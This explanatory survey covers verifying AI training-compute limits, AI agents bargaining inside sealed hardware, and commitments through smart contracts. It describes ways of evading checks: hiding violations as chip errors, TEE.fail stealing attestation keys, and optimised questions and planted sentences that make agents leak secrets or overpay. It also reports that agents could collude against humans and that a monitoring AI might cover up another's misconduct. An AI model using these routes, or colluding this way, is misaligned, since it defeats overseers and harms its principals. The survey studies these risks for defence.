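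An inspector can allow for this by accepting results that are close enough, but that also leaves some room for cheating. Cankaya instead proposes that the developer record the type of chip, the software, how the work was divided between chips and a few other details, so that another computer can repeat the additions in their original order and get exactly the same digits. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters (weights), though in use rather than in training. Peigné and colleagues propose making the chips follow a fixed order during training. When they tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters, training took 1.6 to 8.2 per cent longer, depending on how much text the model processed at once.

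Even then, some mismatches will have innocent causes. Peigné and colleagues expect chips to make roughly 100 to 1,000 unnoticed errors during a large run, and a developer might disguise deliberate changes as such errors. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every mismatch as cheating, but it won't deter anyone if she accepts every excuse. Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, to establish whether a mismatch was an error or cheating, but nobody has yet worked out what those steps should be.

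### Proving the run in zero knowledge

Rerunning training to check it requires putting the developer's secrets in the same room as a rival's machines. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could do all the computing itself and hand over only the proof. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. A chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total almost instantly. A proof system has to express the same operation as equations between whole numbers, which must also show that the chip rounded correctly. To do this, it splits each number into its sign, digits and exponent and handles each part separately. Peigné and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, and the developer must then do cryptographic work on every equation.

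Rounding also rules out a shortcut for checking the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up most of training. In exact arithmetic, one can check that table C is the product of A and B by picking a random column of numbers r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For tables with n rows and columns, this takes about n² multiplications, instead of about n³ to recompute C. But calculating A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, so with rounded arithmetic an honest developer would fail the check.

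Earlier systems avoided this by converting the model to exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. They were still slow. One of them, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a large training run involves millions of passes, each followed by a weight update. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would make it about 500,000 times as expensive.

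Peigné and colleagues accept that figure for the older methods but argue that nobody needs to prove the whole run. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a full description of one training step. It does this with a Merkle tree, which hashes the items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any item would change the root. If there are a million items, the developer can later reveal any one of them and prove it was in the original set by showing about twenty hashes.

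A model processes its input in a series of layers. At every training step, the developer publishes the roots of six tables of intermediate results for each layer. Network taps hash the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent records of a smaller run that never took place. After the roots are published, an auditor picks steps and table entries at random. The developer repeats the chosen step on its own chips and proves only that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs. If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of a table and the auditor picked 4,605 entries, the chance that the auditor would miss the falsification would be about 10^-20. Sampling cuts the work of proving one step by a factor of roughly 100,000.

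The ceiling becomes a running total in the proofs. If F(t) is the number of operations up to step t, each proof shows that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + the operations in step t, and F(t) ≤ the ceiling.

The inspector learns that the run stayed within the limit, but not how the model is built.

The cost estimates are for a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The developer would spend an extra $2 million to $10 million during training, mostly on making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. More than 10,000 challenges, most of them small, would add about $326,000. Ten of these challenges each cover a whole training step and use 1,024 chips for about seven hours.

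Checking the ceiling alone would cost only $15,000 to $25,000, because the obvious ways to break it are easy to detect. A model wider than the declared one produces a Merkle tree of a different shape. Extra training steps add exchanges between machines, which the taps count. If the developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would use data outside the commitment, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

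This system does not exist yet. The main overhead the team has measured comes from fixed-order arithmetic, and the measured 1.6 to 8.2 per cent applies to only one way of dividing the work between chips. Another common way would slow some connections by at least 64 per cent until someone writes new software for it. Nobody has yet proved in zero knowledge, in the chips' own arithmetic, how training adjusts the weights of a model with even a million parameters. The team considers this the most dangerous to the plan of the thirteen open problems it lists. A fundamental obstacle there would force the team to redesign the protocol.

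The plan also leaves out runs spread over several data centres, models that use only some of their weights for each word, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest models increasingly depend on the last two. They expect a first working version to take about three years, so their title's claim that such verification "is possible" is best read as a forecast. Their proofs would still depend on taps that the inspector trusts.

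### Rules built into the chips

Reruns and proofs mostly reveal a violation after it has happened, but a rule built into the hardware could stop a training run when it reaches the limit. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits on each chip count down an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, they block the chip unless it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand such circuits with 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. The processor monitors everything that goes in and out, and erases its secret keys if someone opens the case. Either design could require signatures from several governments, like the weekly permissions Buterin suggested.

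Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms, including these:

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring to find large computing sites | Deployable now |
| Register of chips and their owners | Near term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
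| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development |
| Separate processor in a sealed case | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative |

The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, not from tests. Most of the mechanisms a treaty would need are rated among the least ready. Ansari expects the critical mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for new chips to replace enough of the old ones. The plan also depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. On a pessimistic estimate, that advantage could fade by about 2032. States that import chips may also refuse to buy ones that a foreign government can switch off.

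A state that owns the chips can also attack them in a laboratory. Ansari thinks attacking thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive, and worries more about a back door planted at the factory. The realistic aim is hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, and inspectors who check it. Inspection could then make up for imperfectly secure chips, though it would not reveal a well-hidden back door.

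### Computing that nobody declares

None of these methods can check a machine that the inspector doesn't know about. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training, so a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 3,200 of them for a year at full speed, and in practice perhaps two or three times as many. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), the best-funded AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. An inspector who watched only those developers would miss the rest, even though most of it is not hidden.

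Shavit proposes a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so new chips would be fairly easy to count. Chips sold before the register starts would be much harder to trace, and many lack the security features the plan requires. Some registered chips would also need exemptions, because inspectors cannot yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling.

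A developer might also do secret work on a declared machine. Cankaya suggests filling the machine's memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces of that data within a deadline. If the developer had kept some memory free, the machine would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes one or two millionths of a second instead of about a tenth of a millionth. Nobody has yet shown that a monitor on the network can reliably detect this difference.

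A forbidden run could also be spread across several sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest runs, but Harack and colleagues assume that it will, and design their proposals for small data centres as well as large ones.

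Heat and electricity use can reveal a large site, but not what it computes. Baker and colleagues suggest relying on people to learn what these signs miss. A secret project needs engineers, and one of them may report it, contradict a colleague in an interview or attract the attention of a foreign intelligence service. States could start using these human methods with little preparation, whereas Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the technical methods until research advances. How well the human methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A state that can frighten its engineers into silence may keep a small project hidden for a long time.

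### Whether computation is still the right thing to limit

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on training computation might miss the models it was meant to catch. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, which Ansari calls the most widely discussed threat to this kind of limit. A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one to comparable abilities with much less computation. Running a finished model for longer on each answer can also make it more capable, and a ceiling on training does not count that computation.

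*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. To keep it out of reach, the states would have to lower the ceiling every year, and smaller training runs are easier to hide. It would take 3,200 chips to break the original ceiling in a year of training, but only about 530 to break the ceiling set a year later and about 90 to break the one set a year after that.

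Cheaper computing also creates pressure to raise the limit, because more developers will cross any fixed threshold. Epoch AI concludes that rules based on training computation must either cover a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep inspections manageable but let more dangerous models through, while lowering it to keep up with the danger would bring in far more developers.

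*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using training compute to select models for closer examination, and recommends that regulators update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them. The argument works well for a reporting rule, where a badly placed threshold mostly wastes some effort, but it is less convincing for a ban, where the threshold determines what a state may build.

A more promising reply is that the same records can support other rules. Shavit's transcripts would let an inspector check for forbidden training data, measure how much of the run used reinforcement learning, or test the finished model. Cankaya thinks that total computation is not enough to catch secret development, and wants a system that can identify each piece of work. Such rules cost more to check. Peigné and colleagues estimate that 500 full-step challenges in a $100 million run would cost about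 $7 million, and an inspector might need closer to that many when a violation leaves no obvious trace.

Inspectors who test a finished model also have secrets to protect. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which code that all the parties could inspect ran on data they kept private from one another. The demonstration relied on hardware that can keep a computation secret. Harack thinks current versions of this hardware are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

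## Negotiating through a sealed computer that neither side controls

Hardware that keeps a computation secret could also help two people make a deal when one of them is selling a secret. Suppose an inventor has designed a cheaper battery and needs an investor. The investor won't pay until he knows how the battery works, but after she tells him, he no longer needs to pay, because she can't make him forget it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and it affects anyone who sells information.

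Patents and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) only partly protect inventors, who still have to notice any copying and prove it in court, so many keep quiet. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, many of which never formed a partnership with an investor because their founders were wary of imitation. The paper proposes having two AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment.

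The inventor gives her agent the full design, and the investor gives his agent a budget. Inside the sealed machine, her agent shows his agent everything and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the investor gets the design and the inventor gets the money, which a smart contract could hold until then. If either agent refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes the design and the whole conversation. His agent then keeps no memory of the idea, whereas an investor who had negotiated in person would still remember it.

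### What each side gains

Let ω be the value of the invention with the investor's help, and α the fraction of that value the inventor could earn without him. If she shows him any part of the invention in an ordinary meeting, he can take that part without paying. She therefore shows him nothing and earns αω, while he earns nothing.

In the sealed machine he cannot take the design without paying, so the agents only have to divide the gain from working together. Stephenson and colleagues assume that they divide it equally, which gives a price of

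αω + ½(ω − αω) = ½(1 + α)ω.

If the battery is worth £10 million with the investor and £4 million without him, the gain is £6 million, and the price of £7 million leaves each side £3 million better off. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the machine is secure enough and the agents serve their owners faithfully, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by acting differently.

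They do not assume that any one machine is perfectly secure. The inventor can split her secret among machines run by different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each of the k is detected with probability p, a single detection exposes them all, and each then pays a penalty C. Collusion does not pay as long as

ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

One provider can safely hold a secret worth about £430,000 if the chance of detection is 30 per cent and the penalty is £1 million. The limit rises to £5.7 million if three providers would have to collude, and to £24.7 million if five would. But the agents have to read the design to bargain over it, so either one machine must hold the whole secret or the machines must work on the pieces jointly, which is much slower.

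If the invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor can disclose part of it. Suppose the limit is £5 million and she sells half of the battery design for £3.5 million. The other half is worth £2 million to her, so she has £5.5 million instead of £4 million. This works only for inventions that can be divided into useful parts, and many cannot.

The agents must also be able to judge what they see. Stephenson and colleagues use the example of John Harrison, an eighteenth-century English clockmaker who showed officials a clock accurate enough to find longitude at sea, then waited decades for his full reward. A sealed computer could have studied Harrison's drawings, but testing whether the clock kept time on a rolling ship took a voyage. The scheme seems best suited to inventions that a computer can test by itself, such as software or a new mathematical method.

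### Mathematics, a chip or an AI model as the go-between

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the battery design passes a test without revealing the design, but the investor would have to know which tests to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds and expects a forklift, but gets an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, for example, just knowing that a nuclear chain reaction worked would have helped rival programmes.

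The classic problem in multi-party computation dates from 1982, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. One solution breaks the comparison into logical steps that each turn two binary digits into one. For every digit that enters or leaves a step, the first millionaire picks two random codes, one for 0 and one for 1. She encrypts a table for each step so that any valid pair of input codes unlocks only the correct output code.

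She sends the tables to the second millionaire, along with the codes for her own wealth. He gets the codes for his wealth through a procedure called oblivious transfer, which gives him one code from each pair without showing her which one he took. He then works through the steps, unlocking one code at a time without knowing what the intermediate codes stand for. At the end she tells him what the last code means. Comparing two numbers of 32 binary digits takes roughly a hundred steps, which is very little work for a computer.

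A sealed chip can do the same job with a program of a few lines. Each millionaire sends an encrypted figure, and the program compares the two, announces the result and deletes the figures.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest using an AI model as the go-between. The parties agree on the model, the question, the form of the inputs and the permitted answers. For the millionaires, the inputs would be two numbers and the only permitted answers "first" and "second". The researchers concede that a model is a poor choice for such a simple problem, and have in mind tasks that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, two research groups may want to know whether they are working on the same question without showing each other their notes, or a regulator may want to know, without reading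 all of a firm's code, whether the firm stores passwords unencrypted.

Restricting the answers also limits what can leak, because a single yes or no reveals at most one bit, however badly the model behaves. But twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one record among a million, so the parties have to fix the questions in advance too. Agents bargaining over an invention need to talk much more freely, so they lose most of this protection.

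| Go-between | Suitable tasks | Cost | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | Those that fit a fixed formula | Low for short formulas, but minutes per word for a language model | A hardness assumption, or parties that do not collude |
| Ordinary program in a sealed chip | Those that someone can program exactly | Close to that of normal computing | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine |
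| AI model in a sealed chip | Those that need judgement about text or images | Close to that of running the model normally | The chip maker, the guards and the model |

The model can also be wrong. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, it was right only 35 per cent of the time. It more often succeeded in writing a correct program to do the checking. Current models are far stronger, but where a task allows it, the parties could still have an AI write the program, then inspect it themselves and run it with either of the other two methods.

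Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version of the AI go-between. They found that even a well-sealed machine can leak information through its timing, because longer answers take longer to produce. Their program therefore pads every answer to the same length. When someone searches a private database, the program reads every record in a fixed order so the machine's owner cannot see which one mattered. This makes searches slow, and they consider it impractical for more than about 100,000 records.

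### How attestation works

Before the inventor sends her design to a machine in somebody else's building, she needs evidence that the right program is running there. Attestation provides it in these steps:

1. The two sides agree on a program and read its source code. Each of them compiles it and computes the hash of the result.
2. The chip loads the program into protected memory and hashes what it has loaded. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
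3. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected memory.
4. The inventor sends the chip a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs the measurement, the program's public key and the random number with its attestation key, a secret key stored in the hardware.
6. The inventor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to the manufacturer. She checks that the random number is her own, since otherwise someone could replay an old reply. She also compares the measurement with the hash she computed herself.
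7. If everything matches, she encrypts her design with the program's public key and sends it.

An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its weights and instructions. Duddu and He hash the weights once, which took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then hash the inputs, the instructions and the output, and the chip signs a statement that ties them all to the model. The inventor could later use this statement to show that a particular model, given her file, had made a particular offer. Producing these statements added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time.

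A matching measurement confirms only that the program is the one both sides read. If they overlooked a line that copies the design elsewhere, attestation will still certify the program. Shumailov and colleagues add that because both sides need to inspect what they run, in practice they can use only open code and models with public weights. They also warned in early 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that no data remained after a session, so operators had to turn the power off and on again.

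### When the owner of the machine is the attacker

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack on the sealed environments of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek reported, and attaches a small device that reads the traffic between the processor and its memory. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier estimates were around $170,000. Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, came out a few weeks earlier.

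TEE.fail extracted secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Anyone who has an attestation key can sign any measurement, for a program running on any computer. The inventor could follow all seven steps correctly, find that everything matched, and still send her design to an ordinary machine where the investor can read it. Guarding the server she meant to use would not prevent this, because the key could come from a different server.

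*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD announced it planned no fix, because its product does not cover physical attacks. SC Media reported that Intel does not plan one either. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the makers assure customers that data stay safe even if an attacker has taken over the core of the operating system. But many customers buy the protection because, as *TEE.fail* points out, they are uploading data to remote servers they do not control. The owner of such a server can open its case to carry out a physical attack.

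If the investor owns the machine, he can spend under $1,000 to steal a design that would have cost him £7 million. A device that only listens may leave no trace in the machine's logs. If this cuts the chance of detection from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the most valuable secret that three providers can safely hold falls from £5.7 million to about £92,000. Buying from three different manufacturers helps less than one would hope, because one attack broke the protections of all three.

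Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge the danger of physical access and suggest adding "proof of cloud", which is meant to let the inventor confirm that the machine is in a large cloud company's data centre. The investor cannot easily reach it there, but the inventor then relies on the company's guards and staff. Such a company would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from one battery design, so this seems reasonable for most commercial deals, though less so if the company also makes batteries.

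### What one agent can talk the other into

An unbroken seal does not protect the agents from each other. One agent can still get another to reveal a secret by asking a cleverly worded question, and attestation would not detect this because the language model is still running as attested.

Duddu and He measured how often this happens. Each of the three models they tested held a private document and was supposed to answer other people's questions about it without revealing the names and other details marked as sensitive. With ordinary questions, the models leaked these details in at most 2 per cent of answers. With questions optimised to extract the details, two of the models leaked them in every answer and the third in 57 per cent.

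Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions. They also had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. Word-for-word leaks under attack fell to about 1 per cent. An answer that passed the check took about 11 seconds instead of 2 or 3, and a rewritten one took about 40.

Indirect leaks, such as hints and paraphrases, fell to between 1 and 3 per cent, but this figure may be too low. Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to check the answers and to judge afterwards whether they had leaked, so it could easily miss the same hint twice. The checker also worked from a list of the sensitive details, and an inventor would struggle to list every remark that might give her idea away.

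In the sale of an invention, the investor's agent is supposed to see the design, so the main danger is a bad price. The investor's agent might coax the inventor's agent into revealing the lowest offer it would accept. The inventor might hide a sentence in her design file that instructs any AI reading it to call the battery a breakthrough.

Stephenson and colleagues allow for mistakes by the agents. The inventor's agent rejects low offers, and a budget cap limits how much the investor's agent can overpay. In one of their examples, where the best possible invention is worth 1, the investor stops profiting when payment errors reach 0.4 without a cap, or 0.6 with one. However, these errors are random and average out to zero, whereas an inventor who manipulates the investor's agent chooses the error. If she has found a sentence that makes the agent overpay, she can use it to get the whole budget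 every time, even for a worthless design.

The investor therefore needs a spending cap that ordinary software enforces, so that no argument can change it. In the model, the best cap equals the value of the invention, but he does not know that value when he sets the cap. A real investor would have to choose a sum he can afford to lose. Deleting the record of a failed negotiation makes matters worse, because nobody can then see which tricks the other side tried. If the agents run on models with public weights, a manipulator can also practise on the same models beforehand.

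Agents can also be too suspicious or too trusting of the machine itself. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten language models played the inventor's agent for ten inventions, in a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Information given to the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
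| There is no sealed machine | 0.303 |
| There is a sealed machine | 0.445 |
| There is a sealed machine, and attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
| There is a sealed machine, but attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when attestation failed. When it succeeded, seven disclosed more than they had when merely told that the machine was sealed, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The unproven claim raised average disclosure by almost half, so an investor could learn a lot just by saying that the machine is sealed.

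The experiment used no sealed machine, and it only simulated the attestation, as a result of true or false. Newer models may also react differently. Ordinary software can easily solve part of the problem by checking the signature before it gives the agent the design. But the inventor's agent must still speak once it is safe to do so. In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park had AI agents play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal, with and without a private channel that deleted failed negotiations. The agents formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had the channel.

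### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, paid for Bottazzi and Park's study. ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help AI agents negotiate and make agreements securely, and opened its first general call for proposals in February 2026.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's founding document, starts from the costs of making and keeping agreements that Garfinkel described. AI agents could cut these costs enough for people to make agreements over very small sums. A delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a couple of pence for the pollution the van causes on their street. A borrower could show a lender her financial history and know that the lender had deleted it after the decision. ARIA would use secure hardware now when the stakes are low, but for higher stakes it prefers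 cryptography, where the task is small enough or the parties can bear the cost.

The programme has three tracks. The first is the Arena, a competition in which agents score points for completing tasks and for keeping to their owners' security rules, while rival teams try to make them break those rules. The second pays for free, open-source tools, including software that turns a user's vague wishes into precise rules, negotiates with other agents, chooses a suitable cryptographic protocol and reports what happened. The third funds basic research, including attempts to define and prove security for AI agents as cryptographers do for protocols.

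ARIA began with 14 short projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. They included work at Cambridge on supply-chain data that anyone can verify cryptographically, at Basis AI on formally verified coordination between agents, and at Imperial College London on testing how agents interact. ARIA has since chosen teams for the tools and research tracks and still accepts applications, including for three research centres. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists only one new Scaling Trust contract above £25,000 between April and June, a £27,800 contract for community building, so most of the larger projects have probably not been running for long.

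The Arena will be a physical space in Britain where AI agents run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA offered up to £10 million for a contract to build and run it, and first planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA now expects it to open in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

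ARIA hopes to make progress on coordination separately from intelligence and alignment (making AI systems pursue what their owners want), even with agents that lack both. This seems realistic for the parts that ordinary software can enforce, such as signatures, budget caps and limits on an agent's permissions, but doubtful for the negotiation itself. In the experiments by Duddu and He and by Bottazzi and Park, the outcome depended heavily on how each model responded to what it read. ARIA also warns that talking to outsiders exposes agents to persuasion and to jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to ignore its rules.

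It also warns that agents with cryptographic skills might collude against humans. Two firms could use a sealed machine to fix prices, and the deletion that protects an inventor would then destroy the evidence. The program could instead keep an encrypted transcript for a court to open, which would also help someone whose agent was tricked. But the inventor would then have to trust whoever holds the key with her design.

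## Smart contracts as binding promises, and The DAO

In the battery sale, a smart contract could hold the investor's money and release it when the design was handed over. Most agreements are harder to enforce than a swap because people have to do something later, often where the other side cannot watch them. Each side then relies on the other's promise, which is weak evidence of what someone will do if they can break it without losing anything.

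### A deposit that makes cheating unprofitable

Suppose two fishing companies, A and B, agree to limit their catch in a shared bay. In game theory, a company cooperates if it keeps the agreement and defects if it breaks it. The table gives their profits, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same goes for B. In this situation, called the prisoner's dilemma, both defect and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

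Suppose each company first pays a deposit d into a smart contract, which returns the deposit if the company cooperates and destroys it if the company defects. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − d by defecting, so A does better by cooperating when d is above 2. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − d by defecting, so A does better by cooperating when d is above 1. Any deposit above 2 makes cooperation A's best choice whatever B does. Both companies cooperate and get their deposits back, so they lose only the use of the money while the contract holds it.

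The contract should start only when both deposits have arrived, since otherwise one company would be bound while the other was still free to cheat. It could also pay a seized deposit to the company that was cheated. The threshold would still be 2, but each company would then have a reason to make the other look guilty.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents running AI companies could commit to holding back systems above a certain capability until they have enough safeguards, as long as other companies do the same. If deposits were used to enforce these commitments, each company would have to deposit more than it could gain by cheating. A company probably could not raise that much if cheating might win it a decisive lead in AI.

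### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to cooperate without a deposit. Each side submits a program that reads the other side's program and then chooses what to do. The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). If both fishing companies submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. If B switches to any other program, A's CliqueBot defects and B earns at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing its program, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

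CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the text of the programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents of this kind defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds none, it defects.

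Critch, Dennis and Russell proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each needs to know what the other will do. The argument uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a proof system can show that X would be true if X had a proof, then it can prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The proof system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X, and both programs find that proof and cooperate.

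Smart contracts suit this approach because anyone can read their code, and a published contract can run without its owner being able to alter it. An AI agent could read a rival's contract and publish one in reply. Publishing the agent's own model instead would work poorly, because it is very hard to work out from billions of weights what a model will do, and the owner may want to keep the weights secret. The owner could ask a go-between to vouch for the model, but *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that the go-between might take a bribe to lie.

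Language models can already read and write programs of this kind fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed 12 models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With revealing names and comments removed from the code, the best model was right 88 per cent of the time.

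They then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above, revising them after reading the opponent's previous code. Copies told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types multiplied, cooperators could survive, but so could deceivers. In a harder game of collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both. The programs also used the opponent's code less as the experiment went on. Repeated play encourages cooperation even without published code, so these results are little evidence of what published code would add in a single deal.

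Duclaux and colleagues add that cooperation between AI systems isn't always welcome. If one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between them means covering it up. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other, so a developer may want to limit what the monitoring AI and the AI it monitors can learn about each other.

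### The advantage of committing first

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone (restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). Each fishing company can guarantee itself only 1, by defecting, so some very unequal bargains are possible. For example, if B always cooperates and A cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, A earns 4.2 on average and B earns 1.2.

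A can try to get this outcome by publishing its contract first. The contract cooperates 40 per cent of the time with a partner that has bound itself to always cooperate, and defects against anyone else. B can bind itself and get 1.2, or refuse and get 1. B cannot get better terms by refusing, because A can no longer change the contract.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) presents a general model of contracts that depend on one another. In this model, being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, because the first player can always publish a contract that commits to nothing. If the first contract can respond to the second, its owner can also use it to punish the other player for choosing a strategy the owner doesn't want.

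*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example of extortion. One player has a coin, and the other can demand it and threaten to destroy both players if refused. Normally the threat is empty, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But if a contract will carry it out automatically, the first player does best to hand over the coin.

They also compared two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, a seller could publish a contract that forced the buyer to dispute a delivery she had received, and so lose her deposit. The other scheme did the same job and resisted such threats, so careful design can help. However, they proved that with more than two players, no known fast method can check schemes for this weakness in general.

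Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first, for instance by flooding the network to block rivals' messages. Whoever orders the entries on a blockchain also has an advantage, because they can read other people's transactions and insert their own first. Asking everyone to submit sealed contracts and open them together would help only a little, because an extortionist could show her victim the contract early.

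*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Ransomware would work better if criminals could guarantee to unlock the files after payment. The paper also describes the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance for anyone to intervene, which made the threat more believable but would have made a false alarm far more dangerous.

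### Facts from outside the blockchain

The fishing contract has no direct access to data on how much each company caught, so it needs an oracle to report the catch. A common design has several servers fetch the same fact independently and combines their answers. This works if the dishonest servers are a small enough minority, often less than a third.

Some of the facts that contracts need are private. Suppose Alice wants to prove to a lender's contract that her bank gives her a credit score above 700. She could forge a screenshot, or even the encrypted data from the bank's website, because her browser and the bank share the key that protects it. Allen and colleagues describe an oracle that uses multi-party computation to open the connection jointly with Alice, so that neither the oracle nor Alice has the whole key when the data arrives. Alice commits to the data she received and can then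 prove in zero knowledge that her score is above 700.

Other facts require judgement, and an AI model could act as the oracle for these. Researchers at the oracle company Chainlink had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, settle 1,660 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. It was right 89.3 per cent of the time overall and 99.7 per cent on sport. A similar system that relies on people is right 98.2 per cent of the time. Newer models probably do better, but no oracle is perfect, and errors affect how large the deposit must be.

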